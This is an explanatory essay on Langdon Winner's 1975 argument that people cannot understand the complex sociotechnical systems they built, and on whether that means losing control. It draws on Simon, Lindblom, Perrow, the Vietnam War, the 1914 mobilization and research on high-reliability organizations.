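# Langdon Winner's "Complexity and the Limits of Human Understanding" (1975)

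## The chapter and the Berkeley seminar it came from

In "Complexity and the Limits of Human Understanding", the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that people can no longer understand the technical and social systems they have built. The essay is the second chapter of Todd La Porte's *Organized Social Complexity* (1975), which presented the results of a working group at the University of California, Berkeley. Winner wrote that specialists were analyzing the elements and subsystems of modern society more and more carefully, yet people still "cannot combine the parts of this knowledge" to "make the complex wholes intelligible". The historian Ariane Leendertz (2015), who quotes the passage in *Das Komplexitätssyndrom*, notes that complaints about the fragmentation of specialized science were already old by then. In her view, Winner and his Berkeley colleagues shared a newer fear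 that the social sciences had run into a crisis of knowledge itself.

Winner received his doctorate in political science from Berkeley in 1973, with La Porte's support, and moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) the following year. He returned to complexity in chapter 7 of his *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a book about the idea that technology has escaped human direction. The notes to that chapter cite the 1975 essay twice, for the question of complexity and for its survey of intellectual tools. Leendertz quotes and cites a few passages of the essay itself, but the book is the source for the full argument.

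Winner was concerned with sociotechnical systems, such as airlines and armies, in which machines, techniques, organizations and people work as one system. La Porte (1974) had argued for including people and organizations in *Beyond Machines and Structures*, a reply to the engineer David Billington, who had divided technology into machines and structures (dams and freeways, for example). La Porte objected that this division leaves out the organizations that build, distribute, operate and maintain both. These organizations have economic power and political allies, and many people's livelihoods depend on them. Replacing the internal combustion engine could therefore prove as hard as removing a freeway, because it would destroy occupations. La Porte also thought there was very little systematic knowledge of how particular technologies shape social life. People mostly learned the consequences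 of a large project when they saw the damage.

### The working group and the politics around it

La Porte, a political scientist at Berkeley, started the group in the spring of 1969 to discuss what he called organized social complexity. That April, an alliance of students, hippies, activists and residents had occupied a university-owned demolition site three blocks south of the campus and begun to plant it as a "People's Park". On May 15 the city had 250 highway police seal off the site and put up a fence. Several thousand demonstrators then tried to storm the fence. Police fired birdshot at the crowd, hitting more than 100 people, and a bystander died of his wounds four days later. Governor Ronald Reagan sent in the National Guard, which stayed for 17 days.

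In the preface to the 1975 volume, La Porte recalled how "the familiar smell of riot gas invaded the seminar room" while the members struggled with abstract theory. He had wondered whether social relations could tear because people perceived them too simply, and he decided that they could. He was recalling this six years later, and his account is not evidence of what caused the clashes. Leendertz uses it to show how closely the group's theorizing was connected to the events outside, and the rest of her history supports this.

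The larger disappointment was with the Great Society, President Lyndon Johnson's domestic programs of the 1960s. Social scientists had helped to design several of them. Two sociologists from Columbia University, Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin, helped to shape the Community Action Program, through which the federal government encouraged local participation in poor neighborhoods from 1964. Many of the new local agencies soon became an organized opposition to Democratic mayors, which the planners had not intended. Urban renewal had destroyed 404,000 dwellings by 1967 and built 41,580 in their place, according to one historian's count that Leendertz cites. In July 1967, 43 people died in five days of rioting in Detroit. A presidential commission reported in 1968 that government programs had done little to improve conditions in the ghettos. Not all of this counts against expertise, because social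 scientists had never agreed on the causes of poverty, and money for the programs was being diverted to the Vietnam War. But social scientists had promised to make government more rational, and they now had to explain why their advice had turned out so badly.

Engineers and defense specialists were also promoting systems analysis, which the military and its research institutes had developed to plan weapons programs and logistics. It meant breaking a large problem into connected, measurable parts, comparing ways of dealing with it, and allocating resources accordingly. From the early 1960s the research institute RAND, the consulting firm TRW and aerospace companies such as Lockheed offered the method to city governments. Vice President Hubert Humphrey said at the Smithsonian Institution in May 1968 that the techniques that were going to put a man on the moon were exactly the ones needed to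 clean up the cities. Some of the defense experts treated urban unrest as a national security problem comparable to the guerrilla war in Vietnam.

Computers made the promise plausible. Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had worked on air defense, built computer models of a company in 1961, a city in 1969 and the whole world in 1971. He believed that people could describe the structure of a system piece by piece, but that the mind was "nearly useless for anticipating the dynamic behavior" of the assembled system, which a computer would trace without error. Forrester and Winner began from a similar observation about human limits, and Forrester took it as a case for simulation. His claim about error applied only to the calculation, because the computer would work from whatever relationships the modeler had put in, right or wrong.

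That weakness showed in Pittsburgh and San Francisco, where attempts to guide urban renewal with systems analysis and computer models failed. Garry Brewer, a political scientist at RAND who later contributed to La Porte's volume, examined both attempts and blamed the failures partly on applying models to social problems they weren't designed for. He warned city officials against any model-builder who claimed to be able to simulate virtually anything. He did not give up on simulation, but he wanted a better theory of what the models were supposed to represent. For that, he and others turned to an idea from 1948.

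### Organized complexity

The idea came from Warren Weaver, a mathematician and one of the most influential managers of American science, who explained it with a billiard table. It is possible to predict where one, two, or even three balls will go. With ten or fifteen, Weaver wrote, the problem becomes unmanageable, because although the physics is the same, there are too many variables to follow in the necessary detail. With millions of balls on a large enough table, the problem becomes solvable again, so long as the balls move in complete disorder. Nobody can say where any single ball will end up, but statistical methods will give the average distance a ball travels between collisions, the average number of collisions per second, and how many balls on average will strike a given stretch of the cushion. In the same way, a life insurance company cannot know when a particular customer will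 die, but it can calculate an average lifespan.

Weaver called the case of millions of balls disorganized complexity. He was more interested in middle-sized problems, in which many factors form an organic whole, and he called these organized complexity. Most of his examples came from biology, but he thought the behavior of an organized group such as a trade union belonged here too. Fifteen billiard balls illustrate only half of the difficulty, since they are too many to trace but do not form a whole. In a union, the members, officers and rules depend on one another in a definite pattern, and averaging across them would erase the pattern that an observer wants to understand.

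Weaver thought the limit lay in the methods of 1948, and he described organized complexity as the research program of the next fifty years. He put his hopes in electronic computers, which already calculated 40,000 times faster than a person, and in mixed teams of specialists like those that had planned military operations in the Second World War.

Political scientists then needed to say what made one society or organization more complex than another. Brewer and Ronald Brunner, of the University of Michigan, argued in 1971 that size was decisive, because a system that links more variables can take on more states and has more interactions to obscure the connection between its structure and its behavior. La Porte's own definition, in the opening chapter of the 1975 volume, is broader. As Leendertz (2019) reports in *Amerikanische Policy-Forschung, Komplexität und die Krise des Regierens*, he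 called a set of parts complex when their relationship was organic or interdependent, and its degree of complexity depended on the number of parts, their variety, and the extent of their interdependence. By this definition, a very large organization of similar and nearly independent branches may be less complex than a smaller one whose unlike departments cannot work without each other.

La Porte was still using the distinction in *A State of "The Field"* (1993), a paper on theories of public organizations. He wrote that economic theories assume an advanced division of labor with little interdependence, which he called unorganized complexity. But public agencies were working in ever denser networks with other agencies and private contractors, so differentiation and interdependence were both high. He expected the economic theories to make larger errors as these networks grew denser. He also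 thought that public organizations were changing faster than scholars could study them, so that "we know less of what we need to know" even while knowledge grows. This is close to Winner's 1975 complaint, with La Porte's own field as the example.

### The volume and the debate around it

La Porte divided the volume into four parts. Winner's chapter is in the first, which explains the concept of complexity and its effects. It comes between La Porte's definition and J. Serge Taylor's chapter on technology and organization in the industrial state. The later parts cover planning and systems analysis, research methods, and the prospects for a theory of complexity. Winner's doubt that anyone can understand complex wholes therefore comes before the chapters on how to plan for them.

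Several contributors shared the doubt. Brewer described a vicious circle in which uncertain policymakers hire consultants and gather more information, which brings more actors into the process and makes it more complex. Daniel Metlay argued that where interdependence is strong, every measure has effects outside the field it was meant for. La Porte applied the doubt to government, concluding that people who fail to understand a social organization cannot effectively control it. In a passage that Leendertz cites, Winner referred to the Vietnam War when he raised the possibility that people could lose control over the mass of information and the bureaucracy of their own organizations.

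Winner, Brewer and La Porte also all drew on the architect Christopher Alexander, who had taught at Berkeley since 1963. In his 1965 essay "A City Is Not a Tree", Alexander argued that planners picture a city as a tree of separate units, with neighborhoods inside districts and districts inside the city, although the units of a living city overlap. He thought this habit came from the mind itself, citing psychological experiments in which people faced with a complex organization mentally rearranged it into units that did not overlap. His claim was more definite than a general appeal to human limits because he identified a particular error and where planners could find it. It also conflicted with the view of the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon that complex systems can usually be analyzed in nearly separate parts.

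Harlan Wilson, a political theorist and one of the contributors, warned that "complexity" could become a reflex, an excuse to stop thinking or to do nothing. The risk was real because the word had both an everyday and a technical meaning, and the contributors moved between the two. Leendertz shows Brewer using both senses in one sentence, in which problems become complex in the technical sense and the institutions that deal with them merely become large and complicated. She also notes that La Porte offered no empirical evidence for his claim that groups and organizations were multiplying rapidly and becoming more dependent on one another. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann observed in 1975 that social scientists mostly left the term undefined. He also pointed out, as the American policy researchers had not, that a growing system cannot realize every possible relationship among its elements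 and has to favor a few. Counting the possible connections in a society therefore overstates how many anyone has to understand.

By 1977 the argument had spread well beyond Berkeley. That year George Downs reviewed *Organized Social Complexity* (1977) for the *American Political Science Review*, and *The Limits to Complexity* (Elgin and Bushnell, 1977) brought a version of the thesis to general readers in *The Futurist*. It claimed that as social systems become bigger, more complex and harder to understand, they tend to perform worse, and they become less open to democratic control and easier to disrupt at key points.

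People who accepted the diagnosis drew opposite lessons from it. La Porte, Brewer and Brunner wanted better social science so that government could act more effectively. Other writers of the mid-1970s were alarmed that democratic governments had taken on more than they could manage, and concluded that the state should withdraw from fields where nobody could trace cause and effect. Economists such as Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman used the complexity of the economy as an argument against government intervention in general. The premise that nobody understands the whole does not settle this disagreement, because it applies to dismantling a program as much as to starting one.

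## Why people cannot understand the systems they have built

Winner opened chapter 7 of *Autonomous Technology* with a belief he wanted to overturn, that people know best what they have made themselves. He considered the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes its most eloquent modern defender. Hobbes held that people can prove the truths of geometry because they draw the figures, and that they can be equally certain about politics because they make the state. In *Leviathan* he described the state as an artificial man, with the sovereign as its soul, which its makers could know completely. The idea was older than Hobbes, since Plato had modeled knowledge of justice on a physician's or craftsman's knowledge of his work.

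Hobbes's argument depends on a single maker who has the complete design in mind before the work begins. But according to Winner, millions of people built modern technical systems in bits and pieces over many years. Each of them may know a piece in the way Hobbes meant, but that doesn't mean any of them knows how the pieces work together.

Winner thought this gap also explained why serious writers describe technology as if it were alive. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, for example, wrote that "technique", his word for efficient methods of every kind, had become a self-sufficient reality with its own laws. Winner compared such language to the word "soul", which a skeptic may treat as a placeholder for facts about human beings that nobody has explained yet. In his view, the idea of a technology with a will of its own is a similar placeholder for what people cannot make sense of in the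 complex things they meet every day.

### How specialized knowledge leaves everyone ignorant

In Winner's account, technical work advances when people break some part of the world into segments and reassemble them in a more productive form. The finished product reaches the public, but the knowledge behind it stays with the specialists in each field, because learning it would take anyone else too much time and effort. As fields multiply, both the knowledge and the connections among the parts outgrow what any one person can learn. Winner concluded that nobody understands the whole and that everyone has to take most of it on faith, including the specialists, who depend on one another's work without understanding it.

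Winner did not deny that people collectively know more than ever. By some estimates at the time, scientific knowledge was doubling every ten years. He defined relative ignorance as the share of available knowledge that a given person, group or organization does not understand. Suppose someone understands one thousandth of available knowledge. If the total doubles while her own knowledge grows by half, she knows more than before but understands only three quarters of a thousandth of the total.

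On this definition, relative ignorance must grow as long as knowledge grows faster than anyone can learn. Winner later summed up his position by writing that people "actually know less and less" about the structures that sustain them. The definition does not support that claim, because each person's share of total knowledge can fall even while everyone knows more. Winner also offered no measurements of how well people in earlier centuries understood the arrangements they lived under. The definition also counts all knowledge alike, including much that has no bearing on a given person's life.

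In *The Act of Creation*, the writer Arthur Koestler described a modern man who uses the tap, the heating pipes and the light switch with no idea of the principles behind them. Koestler called him an "urban barbarian" and blamed his ignorance on a refusal to take an interest. Winner accepted the description but thought people were unable, rather than unwilling, to learn more than a tiny portion of what they would need to make their world comprehensible. If Winner is right, curiosity and better schooling would help only a little, rather than cure the problem as Koestler's explanation implies. Koestler's examples suit his own explanation quite well, because an interested adult can learn how central heating works in an afternoon. But Winner's point holds for all such things taken together, because nobody has time to learn how they all work, although a person can learn almost any one of them.

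Winner called the resulting condition manifest social complexity, in which a society has so many specialized, connected parts that nobody can grasp the whole. People in such a society know that the major components usually work and that other specialists know their jobs, and they assume that it all fits together somehow. Winner called this way of understanding "basically religious rather than scientific". That goes too far, because a passenger who has never studied aerodynamics still has good evidence that airliners seldom crash, even though she cannot explain why they stay up, and a run of crashes would change her mind. Her trust rests on the system's record, so it is weakest where there is no record, as with a new system or an old one under new conditions.

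### Complexity out of sight

Banks and travel agencies used to do business face to face or on paper, so a person had to attend to every step. By the mid-1970s, computers and communications equipment were taking over these dealings, along with factory management and the distribution of goods. Winner called the result concealed electronic complexity, because equipment now handled intricate dealings out of people's sight. He thought money might disappear within about a decade. Cash has lasted much longer, but banking has moved in the direction he expected.

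Even when banks kept paper ledgers, nobody understood the whole of a large bank. But a customer or manager who wanted to know what had happened to a payment could, in principle, go from desk to desk and ask. Once a computer does the work, no clerk remembers each step. Someone can still reconstruct the steps, but only if the designers made the computer keep records and somebody on hand knows how to read them.

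Whether a system is opaque depends on who is looking at it and what they are trying to do. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT master's thesis that opens with Winner's passage on manifest complexity, gave the example of an airline reservation system, which may be perfectly clear to the clerks who use it every day but opaque to the systems analysts who have to modify it. The analysts have more technical expertise, but changing a system takes more understanding than using it. Winner seldom said which of these kinds of understanding he meant, and "nobody understands the whole" is a much more serious claim about the people who must repair a system than about its customers.

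### Access, new tools and muddling through

The example of the reservation clerks raises an obvious objection, which Winner considered. People don't need to understand electricity to switch on a garbage disposal, or an airline's organization to take a flight. They only need to know whom to hire and where to plug in. On this view, ignorance is a benefit, because people couldn't travel, work and communicate on the scale they do if they had to understand every device first.

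Winner replied that this busy life is remarkably passive. People constantly use the available technologies but have almost no influence over their design, operation or output. He saw the consumer movement of the 1970s as confirmation. Its members demanded safe, healthy products of good quality, but he thought they really wanted to return to a time when goods were so reliable that nobody had to care how companies made them.

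Winner was right that access to a service gives a person no say in it. But he was answering a point about convenience with a point about power, and he did not show that ignorance keeps people powerless. A passenger with a degree in aeronautics has no more influence over an airline's routes than any other passenger. The consumer movement can also count as evidence against him, since its members put pressure on manufacturers without first learning how to make the products. He came closer to a good answer later in the chapter, where he conceded that complexity seems to pose no problem while systems run without a major hitch. When they go wrong, he wrote, one hardly knows where to begin, and he took his main examples from war. So access is enough for ordinary use, but people who have to repair a failing system or decide whether to replace it need to understand it, and they may be unable to learn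 enough at short notice.

In his 1975 essay, Winner wrote that he had found no new intellectual tool that joined the fragments of knowledge into an intelligible picture of the whole, though other critics who accept the problem might expect such tools to solve it. The tools he had surveyed included systems analysis, artificial intelligence and new ways of coding large masses of information. He granted that they were effective at certain tasks.

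Winner's main illustration was general systems theory. In *General System Theory* (1968), the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy wanted to unify science without reducing everything to physics, since he considered that reduction a farfetched and possibly futile hope. He complained that physicists, biologists and social scientists worked in isolation and could hardly communicate with one another. He wanted scientists in each field to build mathematical models of the systems they studied and then compare them. Where models of quite different things had the same structure, that structure would point to laws that apply to systems in general.

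In the foreword to the same book, von Bertalanffy, the movement's founder, complained that students' technical training was turning systems theory, a remedy for overspecialization, into one more academic specialty among hundreds. Winner concluded that the remedy had become another instance of the problem, and he thought this was generally true of attempts at synthesis.

One case is weak evidence for a general rule, and Winner himself said that it was perhaps too early for a final verdict on the program. The International Society for the Systems Sciences' *General System Theory by Bertalanffy* describes later generations as still deepening, criticizing and applying it. The society is hardly neutral, since it counts von Bertalanffy's theory as part of its founding identity, but the work did continue. A better reason to doubt that general systems theory could have met Winner's demand is that,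 even if the program had succeeded, a law shared by cells, markets and thermostats would tell people only what these things have in common. They would still lack the knowledge they need of how a particular airline's booking, maintenance and crew schedules affect one another.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom agreed with Winner about human limits but thought that society could do without the overview. In "The Science of Muddling Through" (1959), he wrote that a comprehensive survey of the factors in a policy decision demands intellectual capacities and information that people "simply do not possess". His alternative was disjointed incrementalism, in which many actors make policy in small steps and none of them surveys the whole. A decision-maker compares only policies that differ slightly from the existing one, and needs to understand only the immediate context of the choice. Agencies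 adjust to one another by bargaining, and every important interest has what Lindblom called a watchdog if each value that one agency ignores is a major concern of at least one other.

Winner asked what guarantees that this bargaining ends well. He compared Lindblom's theory to Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which people who pursue their own gain often promote the good of society without intending it. Lindblom had added bargaining and small steps to this idea, but Winner thought he had not explained why groups with little knowledge of one another, and little concern for the common good, should produce harmony. Winner pointed to the modern city, where technical systems introduced as improvements were creating as many problems as benefits. He suggested that there may be a second, malevolent hand that does better as confusion grows.

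This reply refutes a stronger claim than the one Lindblom made. He said that the system can often take better account of society's values than any attempt at comprehensive understanding would, and he expressly did not claim that every interest has a sufficiently powerful watchdog. To answer him, Winner needed to compare the two approaches. The troubles of cities do not provide that comparison, because urban renewal was itself a planned program and destroyed far more housing than it built. But Winner did find a real weakness in Lindblom's theory, which requires changes to be small and slow enough for the watchdogs to notice the harm and bargain over it. A new technology can spread through a series of minor purchases, and there may be no agency responsible for tracking the total. Lindblom's method also offers little protection to people whose interests no agency or organized group represents.

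### Systems that come apart into blocks

None of the three objections challenges Winner's central premise that a system with enough connections is unintelligible as a whole. Herbert Simon (1962) gave a reason to doubt it in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He was wary of general systems theory because he hardly expected such different systems to share important properties, but he thought many complex systems do consist of subsystems, which consist of smaller subsystems, and so on. The parts interact strongly within a subsystem and only weakly between subsystems, which Simon called near-decomposability. He was writing mainly about what Weaver had called organized complexity.

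He explained it with a building. The outside walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms let a little through, and each room contains cubicles whose thin partitions barely insulate. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are nearly equal, although the rooms may still differ widely. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run. Over the long run, the rooms affect one another only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the entire building, without tracking the heat that passes between particular cubicles in different rooms.

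Grouping a system's parts into blocks can greatly reduce the number of relations a person has to consider. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2), too many for anyone to consider one by one. If the parts form 100 blocks of ten, each block has 45 pairs inside it, or 4,500 in all, and there are 4,950 pairs of blocks. The total is 9,450, less than 2 percent of the original number. The other 495,000 pairs, those between parts in different blocks, still exist, but treating each block as a unit lets one relation between two blocks stand for the hundred relations between their parts.

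Adding another level helps further. Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds his in one go, and whenever the telephone rings, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora makes subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so an interruption loses him little work. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added. (An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about 2,000, which doesn't affect his point.) He used the story to explain why complex things in nature are so often built in levels: the ones with stable intermediate stages had time to evolve. Levels also make the watch easier to understand. Hora's watch contains 111 assemblies of ten units, each with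 45 pairs, so there are 4,995 relations in all, but nobody has to think about more than 45 of them at a time.

Winner wrote that nobody can comprehend all the interconnections in a technological society, which is surely true. He also wrote that people cannot form a coherent picture of the whole, but this does not follow from the first claim. Simon noted that one can study how two nations deal with each other without tracing each citizen's dealings with every citizen of the other nation. A picture can be coherent and useful even if it leaves out nearly all the detail, provided that the omitted detail has only a small or average effect.

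In social systems that condition often fails. Simon thought that formal organizations mostly meet it, because each employee deals regularly with only a few others, and departmental boundaries act much like the walls of the rooms. But he made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of the economy. In the count above, a single part with strong links to all the others would add 990 relations between blocks. An analyst can treat one such part as a special case, which is roughly what Simon did with consumption. If every block had one, there would be 94,050 strong links between blocks, and the blocks would no longer be a useful simplification.

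Brewer and La Porte, following Alexander, believed that politics and cities were like this. As Leendertz recounts, Brewer thought that people who analyze such systems in separate parts are simplifying reality to fit their own limited minds. She also observes that the American policy researchers passed over another of Simon's suggestions, that complex systems contain much repetition, which an observer can use to describe them briefly. They may have given up on simplification too early. But *Complex systems*, an essay on the blog *Understanding Society*, supports their doubts about cities. Simon's reasons for expecting neat levels apply to things that someone designed or that evolved from simpler stable forms. A city's crime rates, property values and school attendance result from many separate processes, only some of them planned, that strongly affect one another. A business lobby, another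 of the essay's examples, influences both government policy and the strategies of firms, so it does not belong inside either part of the system.

Electronics can further weaken the separation between parts of a system. Simon remarked that telephone wires, like nerve cells, allow strong and very specific interactions over great distances. The computer networks that Winner described do the same for banks and airlines, and a fault in a reservation system shared by several companies can stop all of them at once. An analyst who had studied each company separately while the shared system was working would have had good reason to treat them as nearly independent.

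Simon acknowledged that if some important systems do not divide into blocks, they may largely escape observation and understanding, because analyzing them would take more memory and computation than people have. He left open how far people can understand the world because it divides into blocks, and how far it only appears to do so because they fail to notice the systems that don't.

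## Whether lost understanding means lost control

Ellul wrote that technique accepts no limits and no judgment from outside, and that it has become the judge of what is moral. Winner thought Ellul meant this as more than a metaphor. Ellul took from the sociologist Émile Durkheim the idea that a society has properties that none of its members have, and he extended it to machines and methods. In his view, once millions of people have linked enough of these together, the whole develops a character, and possibly a spirit, that none of the parts has. Ellul also gave this a religious meaning, that people now worship Mammon rather than God.

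Winner used his comparison with the soul to keep what was true in this without the religion or the sociology. If autonomous technology is only a placeholder, the idea should fade as explanations improve. But Winner went further at the end of chapter 7, where he discussed the German philosopher Max Horkheimer's claim that as production and social organization grow more complicated, means "assume the appearance of autonomous entities". Winner objected only to the emphasis on appearance, because he thought that at times the appearance and the reality are impossible to tell apart.

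A gap in people's understanding is not enough to make a machine autonomous, so Winner also had to show that people cannot direct a system they do not understand. He used the term "loss of agency" to mean that nobody effectively directs a system or can answer for what it does.

### From not understanding to not directing

Winner argued first that citizens understand the systems around them less and less accurately. They cannot steer those systems toward consciously chosen and widely shared aims because they do not know what the choices are. Most people attend to their own affairs and follow the rest through what Winner called "haphazard monitoring". The systems then continue on their existing paths, and an observer can discover their goals only by studying their inertia. Winner concluded that the idea of a self-determining people making informed choices about ends and means is "a pathetic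 fantasy".

Winner's argument assumes that people must understand a whole system to direct it, which is often untrue. A driver can get to work without being able to explain the engine. She needs to know where she wants to go, see whether the car is heading there, and have a working steering wheel. A government needs much the same things to direct an army or a power company, although they are far harder to get. So the useful question about any of Winner's cases is which of these was missing, and whether complexity was the reason.

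Winner took the cases from modern war and called them exceptions, but common enough to show that the foundations of technological society are less reliable than some had hoped. The cases can support that modest claim, but not his larger one that the whole society "runs off track".

### The bombing of North Vietnam and the mobilization of 1914

In the summer of 1966, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advised the Pentagon, evaluated the American bombing of North Vietnam. Its experts found that the bombing had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its current level, and that it had strengthened popular support for the government. Military planners had assumed that bombing would disrupt supplies and break the enemy's will, but intelligence staff weren't systematically checking either assumption. They assessed the bombing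 separately from the war in the South, and they counted the bridges, roads and railroad tracks that the bombs destroyed. The experts concluded that nobody had a firm basis for saying whether any feasible level of effort would achieve the stated objectives.

Winner used the case to show that a large system may fail to perceive the circumstances of its own action. He cited the sociologist Harold Wilensky, who traced such failures to hierarchy, specialization and centralization, and thought organizations could reduce them, with some drawbacks, but never eliminate them. The example fits the complaint of Winner's 1975 essay, since the military had plenty of information and had not put it together. But a group of analysts did put it together, in a few months, by asking whether the bombing was achieving its purpose. The bombing's effect was hard to measure but not beyond human understanding. Understanding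 it did not restore control, however, because the campaign continued until 1968. The same analysts recommended an electronic barrier across the demilitarized zone, and they expected the North Vietnamese to overcome each version in turn.

The second case is about command. On August 1, 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II declared a general mobilization, which set in motion Germany's Schlieffen plan for a quick attack in the west. According to the historian Barbara Tuchman, Winner's source, a single army corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and as many trains again for its supplies. If all 40 corps had similar needs, the army required about 11,200 trains. The timetable fixed how many axles would cross a given bridge in a given time. Later that day the Kaiser heard from his ambassador in London that Britain might keep France neutral. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance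 in the west. Moltke answered that this was impossible because "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised".

Tuchman also pointed to evidence that the Germans could have halted the plan. Winner acknowledged this but replied that it was no comfort to the Kaiser, who experienced a machine that he had started and could not stop. But Winner needed to show that the machine was actually autonomous, and the Kaiser's experience shows only that it seemed so to him. If Tuchman's evidence is right, the army could still have changed course, and it did not because Moltke refused and the Kaiser could not tell whether Moltke was right.

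A ruler who does not understand a system depends on the people who do, and they may refuse him by saying that something is impossible. Power then passes to the experts, so someone still holds it. These experts understood the mobilization fairly well, since they had spent a year scheduling every train. It was rigid because they had prepared one plan in great detail and no alternative, and a very simple system can be just as rigid for the same reason.

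A better example, which Winner mentioned in passing, is an air strike during the Vietnam War that destroyed a diplomatic peace feeler. Planners had scheduled the strike weeks earlier, and nobody remembered to cancel it. Nobody chose that outcome. It happened because the people responsible did not connect two things their government was doing, and one order would have prevented it. Winner conceded that lapses like this can usually be solved, both in principle and technically. But he was thinking of accidental nuclear war, and if nobody noticed the next lapse in time, there might be no chance to correct it.

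### How a system supplies everyone with an excuse

A driver who injures a pedestrian while swerving to avoid a speeding car has a partial excuse, since he did not create the danger. Winner observed that members of a large organization always have this kind of excuse. Each acts on someone else's orders or information and handles only part of the task, so each can point to something beyond his knowledge or control. In 1970 a presidential panel on the Department of Defense reported that it often could not find out where in the Pentagon officials had made important decisions, or who deserved the praise or blame for them.

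Winner's gravest examples were two criminal trials. At Adolf Eichmann's 1961 trial in Jerusalem, the defense argued that Eichmann, who had arranged the trains to the death camps, was only a "small cog" in a vast system. Lieutenant William Calley's lawyers made a similar argument after the massacre of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam. Calley's superiors said that they had not known what was happening and could not control everything in the field. Winner wrote that "everyone is safe except the victims" when the lieutenant is excused for being close to the killing and his superiors for being far from it.

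Eichmann and Calley both claimed that obedience excused them, as soldiers and officials did long before there were computers, and both were convicted. Their pleas had little to do with failing to understand a complex system, since Eichmann knew where the trains were going and Calley was standing in the village. The generals' plea is closer to Winner's theme because it does rest on ignorance, but it works only if they had no duty to find out. Winner himself called the excuses "seemingly valid". He showed that complex organizations produce many such excuses, which makes blame harder to assign, but he did not show that nobody is to blame.

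The electronic battlefield comes closer to a real loss of responsibility. The American military was using sensors and computers in Indochina to find targets and direct attacks on them. Raphael Littauer and Norman Uphoff, who edited a study of the air war there, pointed out that a seismic detector cannot distinguish a truck full of arms from a school bus. The operator might sit in an air-conditioned trailer hundreds of miles away, where he saw only lights and radar blips. A retired general told them that in war games, officers whose weapons killed at a distance were much more willing to call for enormous firepower. Winner said that he knew of no rigorous studies of the effect, and one general's recollection of war games is weak evidence. Still, the operator does not know whom he is attacking, and he could not find out from the trailer however conscientious he was.

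But other people knew the sensors had this limit and decided to use them anyway. Winner described something similar called "plausible deniability", in which officials arrange in advance not to be told damaging information, so that they can later truthfully say they did not know. In such cases powerful people have organized their own ignorance to protect themselves, and they lose no control by it. An investigator should therefore ask who set up the arrangement as well as who was present when the harm occurred.

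Winner also applied the point to computer programs that their makers cannot understand, a possibility the AI researcher Marvin Minsky had raised. He doubted that teaching ethics to engineers would help much if they went to work in organizations that made it impossible to act responsibly.

### Accidents and organizations that avoid them

None of these wartime cases shows that complexity alone puts a system beyond control. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued more precisely that two conditions together make serious accidents inevitable. The first is interactive complexity, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) define in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* as the potential for parts of a system to interact in ways nobody planned or expected, so that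 operators cannot see or immediately understand what is happening. The second is tight coupling, which means that a change in one part quickly affects many others.

The accidents Perrow had in mind begin with small, separate failures that combine in an unforeseen way. If the parts of the system are loosely coupled, the trouble stays local while the operators work out what has gone wrong, but if they are tightly coupled, it spreads before they can. Perrow thus added time, a condition missing from Winner's account. People may be able to manage a slow system that nobody fully understands, because they can correct their mistakes as they learn.

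Perrow thought that extra safety equipment often makes matters worse by adding new interactions. In 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl, according to Princeton University Press's page for a later edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*.

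According to MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), later disasters, including Bhopal and Challenger, had borne out Perrow's warnings perfectly. But investigators who look for unexpected interactions after a disaster will usually find some. A proper test would compare the systems that failed with equally complex and tightly coupled ones that ran safely. Management error, production pressure and incompetence might also explain Perrow's own cases. Collins, in *Charles Perrow’s Normal Accidents*, a review on his blog, notes that Perrow spent considerable effort on these factors, although his thesis was that better organization could not eliminate the accidents.

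Perrow thought people could still decide whether to keep risky systems. He wanted them to give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power, but to keep improving systems whose benefits were great enough to justify accepting some accidents. In a passage from the book quoted by CAIDA, an internet research group, he described "systems that elites have constructed, and thus can be changed or abandoned". On this view, operators can lose control of a reactor within minutes while a government can still close the plant.

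La Porte approached the same problem by studying organizations that run dangerous systems with very few serious failures. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, La Porte and Gene Rochlin began this research at Berkeley in the mid-1980s. They called these high-reliability organizations, and studied air traffic control, electrical utilities and the Navy's aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) disagreed with earlier studies that expected most organizations of this kind to fail spectacularly at some point.

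Rochlin and colleagues described an aircraft carrier much as Winner might have. They wrote that flight operations are so complex that "no one, on or off the ship" can know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely and on schedule, or the order of the tasks. The crew is young and largely inexperienced, half the officers leave each year, and the crew has to rebuild its working routines about every eighteen months. Yet Rochlin and colleagues found that the Navy performs very well. The work is divided among small groups that each know their own tasks, much as in Simon's account of systems made of blocks.

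The safety record has improved. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. These totals are not adjusted for how much the Navy flew each year, and better equipment may explain some of the drop. Angled flight decks and mirror landing systems, for example, made carriers easier to land on.

Dulac and colleagues deny that the Berkeley findings refute Perrow. They point out that air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors with carefully limited handoffs, which gives everyone time to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. These systems are therefore more loosely coupled than they look, and Perrow's theory would predict that they are safe. La Porte himself, with Paula Consolini, had written that people in such organizations "know almost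 everything technical about what they are doing".

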